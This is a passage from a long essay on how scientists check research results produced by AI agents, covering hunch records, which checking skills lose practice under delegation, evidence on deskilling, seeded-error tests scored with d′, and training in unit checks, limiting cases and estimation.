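1. Before investigating, write down what seems wrong and how likely it is to be wrong. An hour's search through a long analysis will often turn up some flaw, and without a note it's easy to believe that this was the flaw one had sensed.
2. Name the check that would settle the question, and the result that would mean nothing is wrong.
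3. Run the check and record the outcome, including false alarms.
4. From time to time, check a few randomly chosen results that raised no suspicion.

An invented record might look like this:

| Hunch | Confidence | Check | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary enzyme shouldn't still be gaining activity at 95 °C | 80% | Look up the temperatures in the raw file | Right: they were in Fahrenheit |
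| Two surveys with a response rate of 61.3% must be copies | 60% | Count the responses in both files | Wrong: the rates really were equal |
| The baseline of this spectrum is too flat | 50% | Plot the raw spectrum on top of it | Right: the agent had smoothed it |
| This new theory seems contrived | 70% | None yet | Open |

Suppose a scientist reads 100 results from an agent in a year, has a hunch that 20 of them are wrong, and is right about 12. The scientist also checks a random 20 of the other 80 results and finds two errors, which suggests there are about eight errors among those 80. The scientist therefore had hunches about 12 of roughly 20 wrong results and eight of roughly 80 correct ones. A hunch from this scientist multiplies the odds that a result is wrong by about (12/20)/(8/80) = 6.

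These figures are uncertain. Twelve right out of 20 could reflect a long-run rate anywhere from about 36% to 81%, and two errors in the sample of 20 could mean anywhere from two to about 23 errors among all 80. Separate figures for each kind of task and each model would be best, because expertise varies from task to task, but few people have enough hunches for that. Noting the task and model next to each entry would at least let them see large differences between tasks or models later.

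A hunch can be worth following even if it is usually wrong. If a check takes ten minutes and a missed error would cost five hours, the check pays off whenever the chance of an error is above 1 in 30. The record is more important when the check is expensive. If nobody can name a check, as with the contrived theory, the hunch is a reason to ask for more evidence but not to reject the result. (The theory's prior plausibility is a separate question.)

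If the same sort of hunch keeps proving right, it makes sense to identify the cue behind it and turn it into a written check. Researchers turned the nurses' cues into a training programme for new nurses. A written rule can even be more accurate than the person it came from, because it is consistent. In a 1970 study that Kahneman and Klein describe, the psychologist Lewis Goldberg worked out how each of 29 clinicians weighed the scores on a personality test. Formulas using those weights almost always gave more accurate diagnoses of new patients than the clinicians themselves did.

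Someone who has no hunch about an important result can adapt Klein's "premortem". In a premortem, a team imagines that its plan has failed disastrously, and each member takes two minutes to write down why. Scientists could do the same with an agent's result by imagining that it has turned out to be wrong. People tend to think of more criticisms when they treat failure as certain.

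## Which checking skills get the least practice under heavy AI use

Scientists learned most of the skills these checks require by doing research themselves, and AI agents now do a growing share of it. Nobody seems to have measured whether scientists are getting worse at checking. But several large studies show which tasks scientists hand over to AI, and this gives some idea of which skills get the least practice.

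### What scientists delegate

Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, combined about 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini models, an inventory of over 2,600 specialized scientific models and a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. Most of the team works at Google or Google DeepMind. Scientists used general models mainly for analysis, coding and preparing manuscripts, and specialized ones for predictions, classification and generating data. Nearly half of those surveyed used AI every day. Those who saved time saved nearly seven hours a week on average and spent most of that time on more research.

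According to Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, 89% of the scientists who save time by using AI spend more than a tenth of that time checking its outputs, and 46% spend more than a quarter. The average share is therefore at least 0.46 × 25% + 0.43 × 10%, or about 16%, which is a little over one hour for someone who saves seven hours. These are the scientists' own estimates. The survey also recruited through online panels, so frequent AI users may be overrepresented.

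What an hour of checking involves depends on the field. In Gamble's *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (2026), Codreanu explains that mathematicians and computer scientists review a proof or some code, while life scientists test the output in a wet lab.

In an OpenAI study, *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) analysed over half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists who had signed up for a ChatGPT plan for researchers. On average, the scientists asked ChatGPT to clarify, check or revise its output after about a third of their requests, and more often when a request took greater expertise. The messages don't show checks done on paper or at the bench, so the true share is probably higher. In a Chinese news report, *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI*, 许 (2026) reports that about 45% of the 251 participants who answered a survey said time spent checking or correcting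 answers limited AI's value.

The survey by O'Brien and colleagues comes closest to showing which checks people use, at least for code. Of its 506 accounts, 56 mentioned domain knowledge or intuition, 38 mentioned comparison with a known result, and only six mentioned calculation by hand. One researcher admitted to reading the code less and relying more on running it as it grew more complicated. There is no matching survey from before AI, so these counts don't show a decline.

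### Ranking the skills

A skill is at risk of disuse if daily work rarely demands it, people used to learn it from work that agents now do, nobody notices when people skip it, and it is hard to practise separately. In this table, each "yes" counts one point and each "partly" half a point. The answers are inferences, and others could reasonably answer some differently.

| Skill | Rarely demanded? | Learned from work now delegated? | Neglect goes unnoticed? | Hard to practise separately? | Points |
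|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing an instrument's usual faults, in an automated laboratory | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 4 |
| Knowing where data and analysis code usually go wrong | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | 3½ |
| Choosing a limiting case that would reveal an error | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | 3½ |
| Finding errors in a long text that nobody has flagged | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | 2½ |
| Estimating an answer before seeing it | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | 2½ |
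| Judging whether an effect is too large | Partly | Partly | Yes | No | 2 |
| Knowing an instrument's usual faults, where people run it | No | No | Yes | Yes | 2 |
| Running a named check | Partly | No | No | No | ½ |

Instruments appear twice because the amount of practice people lose depends on who runs them. A physicist who never connects a cable has no chance to learn that a loose one can delay a signal, and no textbook exercise replaces this experience. Researchers are also automating the analysis of measurements. In *有了AI，人的科研能力是否会退化* (母, 2026), a discussion among six researchers in the Chinese newspaper Guangming Daily, Zhang Zhengde of the Institute of High Energy Physics describes an agent that adjusts the fit of a material's structure to neutron measurements. On data from five materials, it matched human experts and was about five times as efficient. People who no longer do such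 fits themselves will see fewer of the ways a fit can go wrong, which is the knowledge the A-Lab's critics relied on.

Most laboratories are still far from this. In the survey by Codreanu and colleagues, about 44% of scientists said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages of research, such as experiments and data collection. Hall quotes James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, who says that automation works mostly for some chemistry experiments and is much harder for work with animals. If AI produces more ideas to test, the people who run experiments may for now get more practice with their instruments than before.

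Scientists already delegate much of their work on data and code, so they get less practice at finding faults in it. Handling data was the most common task in the accounts O'Brien and colleagues collected (24%), and debugging came third (17%). Someone who merges two tables by hand and sees the number of patients double will look for duplicates next time. If an agent fixes the merge before anyone sees it, nobody learns to do this. People can practise on old files, but only on faults that someone has already found.

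In the Guangming Daily discussion, Ye Tao, an engineer at the China University of Mining and Technology, gives the example of a camera and a motion sensor whose clocks disagree. A researcher should ask where the error comes from, and how much harm an error of one millisecond does compared with one of a few dozen microseconds. Asking an AI model for a fix is easier, and the fix may work, but the researcher then hasn't learned why it works or when it would fail.

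Checking limiting cases gets the same score for similar reasons. People who derive formulas by hand often drop a sign or a factor, and find out when the formula fails in a simple case. After enough of these failures, they can more easily see which case is worth trying. When an agent reports a formula with a list of passed tests, the person neither makes these mistakes nor has to choose a case. Textbook problems help only partly, because they have well-known limits and a new result may not.

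Heavy AI use can demand more of this skill from supervisors who choose to look for problems, because agents run a check within minutes once someone names it. That was Schwartz's experience, and Nguyen's agent, too, made progress only when its supervisor named the physical effect it had missed. But nothing in the work forces people to look for problems when every test has passed, and as models get better at choosing standard limits, people will have fewer occasions to suggest one.

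Scientists still read a lot, so they get some practice at looking for errors nobody has flagged, but they may be delegating part of this too. 许 reports that more than a quarter of the scientists in OpenAI's study used ChatGPT to assess manuscripts, although many journals restrict or forbid this in peer review. Reading is also their largest single use of ChatGPT, making up 28% of the average scientist's research messages, according to 智东西's *科学家拿AI干什么？* (2026). Delegating reading also affects how well scientists can judge effect sizes, because a reader who sees only a summary without numbers doesn't learn what size of effect is normal. But anyone can practise that skill by covering a paper's results and guessing them before looking.

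Estimating an answer beforehand is the easiest skill to skip, because the agent's answer arrives within minutes and influences any estimate made afterwards. Estimation still ranks only in the middle because it takes no equipment and people can practise it on any number in a newspaper. Students also rarely estimated answers before they had AI, so they had little practice to lose.

Running a named check, such as multiplying out the units or testing whether a mean is possible, is the skill least at risk. An agent will often do it, so people may get little practice, but they can relearn it from written instructions in minutes. A skipped check is also easier to notice than a limiting case nobody thought of, because a reader can see from the log that an agent never tested a formula's units, but can't use the log to find the cases everyone missed.

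The first three skills still rank highest, and the named check lowest, if any one of the four questions is left out. This supports the idea that choosing a check and knowing a system's usual faults are more exposed to lost practice than running a check. The case for estimating is weaker because its rank depends on whether people bother to practise it. The points measure lost practice, not the damage that follows. If an agent always chose the right limiting case, a scientist could forget how to choose one and never need the skill.

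### The closest evidence on skill

*Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes two studies that measured how working with AI affects people's own abilities. Neither study tested how well scientists check results.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), researchers at Anthropic, ran a randomized trial in which 52 software engineers did a basic coding task with a programming library. All of them could search the web and read instructions, and half also had an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, the group with AI averaged 50% and the other group 67%. The gap was especially wide on questions about diagnosing errors in code.

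Random assignment makes it likely that the assistant caused the difference, but the size of the effect is less certain. With 26 people per group, a simple comparison reaches significance only if the difference is at least about 0.55 standard deviations, so the measured effect probably exaggerates the true one. The trial also covered only one task. Engineers who use an assistant for months may eventually learn a library by returning to it many times, or they may never need to learn it.

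The debugging result is still the best evidence for the second question in the table, because it suggests that people learn to diagnose errors partly by writing code themselves. The engineers who used AI produced code without learning the concepts behind it. But nobody asked them to check the assistant's work, and a group told to find mistakes in it might have done better.

In the second study, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) followed physicians in Poland who had each performed at least 2,000 colonoscopies. The physicians received an AI system that marks adenomas, a type of precancerous growth, on the live image, but they could use it only on some days. In the three months before they received it, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of colonoscopies. In the three months after, they did so in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they performed without AI.

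That is a fall of about a fifth, equivalent to an odds ratio of 1.37 or d = 0.18, so its size is not suspicious. The study's weakness is that it compares two periods, and the patients or working conditions might have changed between them. It did not randomly assign physicians to work with or without the system for three months. Yuichi Mori, one of the researchers, says more studies are needed to confirm the effect.

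The physicians also may not have lost any skill. The researchers suggest that constant exposure to such tools can make clinicians less motivated, focused and responsible when making decisions without AI. If that is the cause, the physicians could still recognize an adenoma but were looking less carefully, and they might recover quickly. Either way, they missed growths they would have found before. Of the skills in the table, looking for growths is most like searching a long text for errors that nobody has flagged, because people given an AI reviewer's list of flags may also be tempted to look only at what it marked.

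Actually forgetting a skill probably takes longer. Lenharo also describes a 2018 study in which the information-systems researcher Tapani Rinta-Kahila looked at accountants who had used an automated system for more than ten years. After they lost the system, they no longer knew how to do several routine tasks. The system did not use AI, and doing a routine task is a different skill from noticing an error in it.

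### Whether checking AI is practice enough

Some argue the opposite, that AI gives scientists more practice at judging results. *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini* (2026), a collection of case studies, predicts that theorists will spend less time on mechanical derivations and more on hypotheses and rigorous verification. In the Guangming Daily discussion, Chen Xiaole, who studies natural peptides (short chains of amino acids) at Fujian Medical University, flatly denies that AI weakens research ability. To identify a peptide, researchers used to assign the fragments in a mass spectrum one by one and work through more than a hundred candidate sequences. AI can now rank the candidates, and Chen argues that this leaves researchers more time for questions that need scientific insight.

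This is probably true for Chen, who spent years working through sequences by hand, but a student who starts with the ranked list may not learn what a wrong assignment looks like. Chen's argument shows that an expert can delegate this work without immediate harm, but not how the next expert will learn.

A better example of AI as practice comes from Chen Xi, who maps the wiring of zebrafish brains at the University of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The team cuts a brain into more than 20,000 thin slices and aligns on the order of a million images of them, a process in which small errors add up. Chen Xi asked a language model what would follow if the errors were systematic instead of random. The answer listed several possible causes, including slice order, image distortion, uneven staining and mechanical drift, and the team then had to check each one. Working this way exposes a person to possible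 faults that they might otherwise take years to encounter, although it took an experienced researcher to think of the question.

Miao Dongjing of China's National Institute of Metrology is more worried. Miao argues that correcting an error follows standard procedures, but sensing where an error might be depends on intuition built up over a long time, so that sense fades first and the person may not notice. This matches the ranking in the table, but it is one metrologist's opinion and not separate evidence for the ranking.

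The disagreement is about whether people learn to check results mainly by checking them or by doing the work themselves. If checking is enough, an hour a week spent checking an agent's results could be better practice than seven hours of routine work in which few errors came up. If people learn mostly from their own mistakes, that hour can't replace the seven. The trial by Shen and Tamkin supports learning by doing the work for beginners in programming. There is no comparable trial for experienced scientists.

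Running code to see whether it crashes gives hardly any practice in judging a result, and it was the only check in 31 of the 88 debugging accounts that O'Brien and colleagues analysed. To learn from practice, people also need to find out whether their judgements were right. In the survey by Codreanu and colleagues, 41% of scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. These scientists presumably now have to decide more often which ideas deserve an experiment, but they don't find out whether the ideas they never test were right.

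Ye expects researchers to diverge. Those who leave the problem, the method, the code and the interpretation to AI may work fast for a while but gradually lose the ability to do independent research. Others will define the problem and the standard of proof themselves, then use AI to challenge their conclusions, and may think harder than before. This seems more likely than a uniform decline, so an average over all scientists could hide a serious loss in some groups.

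### Trainees who never learn and experts who forget

Delegation affects trainees and experts differently. The most important question in the table for trainees is whether people used to learn the skill by doing work that agents now do, while for experts it is whether their daily work still requires the skill.

*The Agentification of Scientific Research* (2026), a physicist's perspective, points out that papers leave out most of the experience gained during the research, so each new student has to rebuild practical understanding that others already have. Students have mostly done this through routine work, as Schwartz also remarks, and people delegate that work first. Agents could help by recording every failed attempt, but students probably learn less from reading about someone else's failed attempts than from making their own.

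Trainees are also poorly equipped to notice the gap. In the survey by O'Brien and colleagues, people with less than about four years of programming experience tended to trust the AI tool more than themselves to do the task, while those with more experience tended to trust themselves more. Yet beginners and experienced programmers reported similar kinds and numbers of checks. A supervisor who asks only whether a student ran the code and looked at the output may therefore get the same answer from a beginner as from an experienced programmer, even if the beginner would not recognize a wrong output.

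How trainees use AI probably matters as much as how often they use it. Rosen (2026) reports in *Is AI making us dumber?* that studies suggest AI weakens learning when it replaces effort, and that tools which guide people instead of giving answers may preserve their skills. A student could derive a formula first and then have an agent check it for mistakes, so the student still gets the practice and receives feedback sooner.

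Experts already have the skill, so they can fall back on it but can also lose it. They may delegate more of the detailed work than beginners do. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent, most of them presumably outside science. People made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of those about how to do it. The more a person knew about the subject, the more work Claude did per instruction. An expert who works this way keeps practising how to plan an analysis but gets little practice with details such as whether a filter drops patients or a merge duplicates them.

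Both problems can go unnoticed in a research group for years. Suppose a group has two senior scientists who learned to do everything by hand and eight students who have always worked with agents. As long as the two seniors read every important result, the group catches about as many errors as before. Within a few months of their retirement, it loses most of its ability to choose a revealing limiting case, although none of the ten has forgotten anything.

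## How to test and maintain the ability to check

A research group doesn't have to wait until its senior scientists retire to find out whether anyone else can check its results. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, propose testing people with seeded errors, which are known mistakes that someone plants in otherwise sound work. The head of a laboratory could do it like this:

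1. Choose one class of error that would do real harm, such as a merge that duplicates patients, a leak from the test data into the training data, or a sign error in a derivation.
2. Take pieces of work that someone has fully verified, plant one such error in about half of them, and leave the rest clean. Whoever does this should not take the test, and should keep a list so that no altered file gets back into use.
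3. Give people cases they haven't seen, with the data and code they would normally have and a realistic time limit, but no AI.
4. Count the hits (faulty cases they flag) and the false alarms (clean cases they flag). Ask what they think is wrong too, because people can flag a faulty analysis for a bad reason.

Errors that agents actually made are probably the best test material, since invented ones may be too easy to spot. It therefore makes sense to keep the faulty version whenever someone catches a real error.

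As with the tests of AI checkers, the test result applies only to the type of error tested. People also search harder when they know that half the cases are faulty than they do on an ordinary day. To see how they check routine work, the head can announce that it will contain a few planted errors, and then reveal each one before anyone relies on the affected result.

### Telling skill from caution

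Someone who flags everything catches every error, so the hit rate alone means little. Detection sensitivity, written d′, combines it with the false-alarm rate:

$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false-alarm rate})$$

z(p) is the value below which a share p of the standard normal distribution falls. For example, z(75%) is 0.67 and z(5%) is −1.64, so a person who catches 75% of errors and flags 5% of clean cases has a d′ of 0.67 + 1.64 = 2.3.

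| Errors caught | Clean cases flagged | d′ |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 5% | 2.3 |
| 90% | 40% | 1.5 |
| 50% | 5% | 1.6 |
| 21.5% | 5% | 0.9 |
| 5% | 5% | 0 |

The person in the second row catches the most errors but is worse than the first at telling faulty work from sound work. If the second person flagged only 5% of clean cases, their hit rate would fall to about 46%.

A reliable score requires many cases. With 100 faulty and 100 clean ones, d′ has a standard error of about 0.25, so two such tests a year apart can show a decline only if d′ falls by about 0.7, roughly the difference between catching 75% of errors and catching half. Ten people could share the 200 cases, each needing a little over three hours at ten minutes per case, but the combined score would measure the group. One person's 20 cases would give a standard error of about 0.8, far too large to rank colleagues.

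The same cases can show whether people add anything to an AI checker. If the two contribute independent evidence, their squared scores add up. Suppose people alone score 1.6 and the AI alone scores 2.5. Together they should score √(1.6² + 2.5²) = 3.0, and at 5% false alarms they should catch 91% of the errors instead of the AI's 80%. If people who use the AI score only 2.5, they are probably deferring to it or finding the same errors it finds. (Some of the shortfall may also arise because the AI reports only "pass" or "fail", which leaves out how sure it is.)

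### How a better checker can weaken its users

Gan and Gan also offer an economic argument for why an organization might let these scores fall. Practice takes time, and it is useful when people catch errors that the automated checker would have missed. A better checker misses fewer errors, so each hour of practice prevents less harm while the checker works. A sensible organization therefore practises less, which leaves its people less prepared when the checker fails.

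They illustrate this with three organizations that differ only in the quality of their checker. All of them flag 5% of clean cases:

| Checker | Errors caught while it works | When it first fails | Five periods later | Ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.1% | 77.8% |
| Middle | 91.1% | 50.0% | 69.7% | 74.6% |
| Strongest | 99.3% | 21.5% | 62.6% | 71.5% |

The organization with the strongest checker stops routine practice entirely and keeps only a little training. When the checker fails, the organization's staff do only somewhat better than people with no training for the task, who would catch about 13%.

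These figures come from a model, not data, and Gan and Gan chose its parameters for illustration. In the model, ability shrinks by 15% per period without practice or training. A working checker has a 3% chance of failing in the next period, and a failure lasts about eight periods on average. A "period" has no fixed length, so the model doesn't show whether a group would lose its skill in months or decades.

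Even in the model, the strongest checker is worth having. Over a long history that includes the failures, the organization that uses it misses 8.8% of errors, compared with 15.0% for the one that uses the weakest checker. During failures, however, the organization with the strongest checker misses more errors, 41.3% compared with 23.0%. Letting skill decline can therefore be a reasonable choice, unless errors during a failure are unusually frequent or harmful, or someone else bears the damage. With the middle checker, an organization that bears only 30% of the harm would catch 23% of errors at the start of a failure, compared with 50% if it bore all the harm.

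The model's main assumption is that a better checker makes human skill less valuable, which is plausible when the checker and the human look for the same errors. But some tools produce output that an expert has to interpret, such as the list of 872 alleged errors in astrophysics papers. When such a tool flags more problems, skill in judging them could become more valuable, even if people have less reason to practise finding errors nobody has flagged.

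A total failure also threatens most laboratories less than it would a power station, because a group that loses its AI checker for a week can usually wait. A checker that keeps running but misses a new kind of error is probably more dangerous. The model covers a failure only once people recognize it. Regularly testing the AI on new seeded cases drawn from current work could reveal the problem earlier.

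The argument is therefore a good reason to expect some decline, but it doesn't show how large the decline would be. The fall in unaided detection among the Polish colonoscopists is consistent with the argument but could have other causes.

An organization can also decide in advance on a minimum share of errors that its people must be able to catch. In the model, requiring them to catch at least half during any failure adds about 15% to the costs of the organization with the strongest checker and nothing to those of the other two. Planning to retrain people after a failure isn't enough, because they lose skill before the training helps. Suppose they lose 10% of their trained ability per period and new training takes four periods to help. They would have to catch about 60% of errors at the start to still catch 50% in the fourth period.

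### What reactor operators and pilots have to do

Some regulators require practice. In the United States, a licensed reactor operator must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts in that role every quarter. An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before resuming the role. All licensed operators take an operating test every year and practise specified abnormal events, on a simulator if necessary. An airline pilot must have made at least three takeoffs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the past 90 days.

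Some evidence suggests that a long career is a poor substitute for recent practice. Gan and Gan cite a study of 126 randomly selected airline pilots in which recent flying predicted performance on a manual approach better than total flight experience did. They also cite simulator research in which pilots who relied on automation retained their manual control better than the cognitive skills needed to fly by hand. Neither result shows that a legal minimum for recent practice works.

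Encouraging practice without measuring it has a poor record. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to let pilots fly manually more often. Three years later, government auditors found that the agency was poorly placed to determine how often pilots flew manually.

A laboratory could copy three parts of the reactor rules by requiring a minimum amount of unaided checking, a regular test, and supervised work for anyone who falls below the standard. For example, each member could check one important result a month before opening the AI's review, and the whole group could take a seeded test twice a year. Nobody seems to have tested such a scheme in research.

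Counting hours would not work well in research, because scientists seldom learn which errors they missed. A research quota should therefore include cases with known answers. Someone also has to keep these cases up to date, because the errors in AI-made research change with the topic and the model, unlike the fixed list of emergencies that reactor operators can rehearse.

### Which checks people can learn

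Training has to make checking a habit as well as teach the technique, since many physics students can check units when told to but rarely do so otherwise. The most encouraging result comes from an introductory physics lab course described in *Teaching critical thinking* (2015). Instructors repeatedly told students to compare datasets with each other and with models, and to act on what they found, then gradually withdrew these instructions. Afterwards, the students were 12 times as likely as a control group to propose or make improvements to their methods without prompting, and four times as likely to identify and explain a limitation of a physical model using their data.

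Students can learn to evaluate formulas too. *Evaluation as a Means for Learning Physics* (Warren, 2005) describes a comparison of two large introductory courses, with activities that taught how, when and why to use checks such as special cases. In the results, published in 2010, students who did these activities understood both unit checks and special cases much better, and the activities affected how well they solved problems. Hofmann and colleagues conclude from several such studies that students learn unit checks well when taught, but need sustained practice with special and limiting cases. A single workshop may therefore be enough to teach unit checks, but not how to choose a revealing limit.

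Ordinary study may also help. In *An Investigation of Students' Use and Understanding of Evaluation Strategies* (Akinyemi, 2021), first-year students mostly checked their computation, while third-year students also asked whether the equation accurately described the physical world. But students who reach the third year may have been better at this from the start.

There is less evidence on estimation. Teachers often recommend Fermi problems, which ask for a rough answer from everyday knowledge, like the question about blades of grass. But a 2019 review found no study that tested whether these problems improve people's ability to estimate.

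*Understanding of Size and Scale and Order-of-Magnitude Reasoning in Secondary Science* (Loretan, Delaval and colleagues, 2024) compared two ways of teaching order-of-magnitude reasoning to 15- and 16-year-olds. Over eight weeks, some classes studied worked examples and explained the reasoning behind them, while others did conventional exercises on the same content. One worked example estimated the number of seconds in a year as (3.65 × 10²) × (2.4 × 10¹) × (3.6 × 10³) ≈ 3 × 10⁷.

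The classes with worked examples scored 0.61 standard deviations higher on a test of basic skills with numbers, scales and units, and 0.59 higher on the unfamiliar task of making France's national debt of about two trillion euros understandable. The difference was not significant on a written task about converting units and calculating with powers of ten.

This was a careful classroom study, but it didn't randomly assign students, and the final tests came right after the teaching. It also compared two ways of teaching estimation, so it doesn't show how much better either one is than no teaching. In a laboratory, an experienced member could explain a few estimates step by step before setting exercises.

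None of these studies tested whether trained people catch more errors in finished work by someone else, let alone by an AI system. A laboratory can find out by giving a test with planted errors before and after its own training, using new cases each time.

### Deciding what to hand over

Osano proposes two principles for university mathematics that also make sense for training researchers. The first is that students should build the knowledge needed to understand and check a kind of work before they routinely hand it to AI. This often requires unaided practice, but students don't have to do every step by hand. The second is that people should delegate only what they can verify. The limit depends on the person and the task, so a student might safely delegate an integral but not the choice of a model.

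One of Osano's examples concerns a fish stock P that grows at a rate r towards a ceiling K while people catch a constant amount H per year:

$$\frac{dP}{dt} = rP\left(1-\frac{P}{K}\right) - H$$

The stock grows fastest at P = K/2, where it adds rK/4 a year. Suppose an agent estimates that r is 0.4 per year and K is 10,000 tonnes, and recommends the maximum sustainable catch of 1,000 tonnes. The arithmetic is right, so someone who can only substitute numbers into the formula would approve the answer. Someone who has worked through the equation would see that it leaves no margin for error. If r is really 0.36, the stock can add at most 900 tonnes a year, so a catch of 1,000 shrinks it every year until no fish are left. With a catch of 800, a healthy stock would survive the same mistake.

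One way to apply the second principle is to test people with seeded errors. A student could start delegating merges after reliably finding seeded errors in other people's merges, and keep doing other tasks by hand until passing a similar test on them. The principle would be too demanding if it applied strictly to every individual, because scientists have always relied on colleagues for work they couldn't check themselves. It seems enough that several people in the group can verify the result.

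The first principle has some experimental support, though it comes from a short study of beginners. Osano cites a field experiment with nearly a thousand secondary school students, in which unrestricted access to a GPT-4 tutor improved their practice work but lowered their marks on a later exam taken without it. A version that gave hints and withheld answers did not lower their exam marks.

Osano admits that nobody has validated the two principles, and that the need to construct derivations first may be an artefact of how people have taught mathematics until now. Perhaps students could learn to judge derivations by examining hundreds of correct and faulty ones, with immediate feedback, and doing few themselves. Research groups could test this by randomly assigning new students to learn either this way or by constructing derivations first, then giving both sets of students the same seeded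 errors a year later. With about 100 faulty and 100 clean cases for each set of students, the test would require several groups to work together but no new technology.
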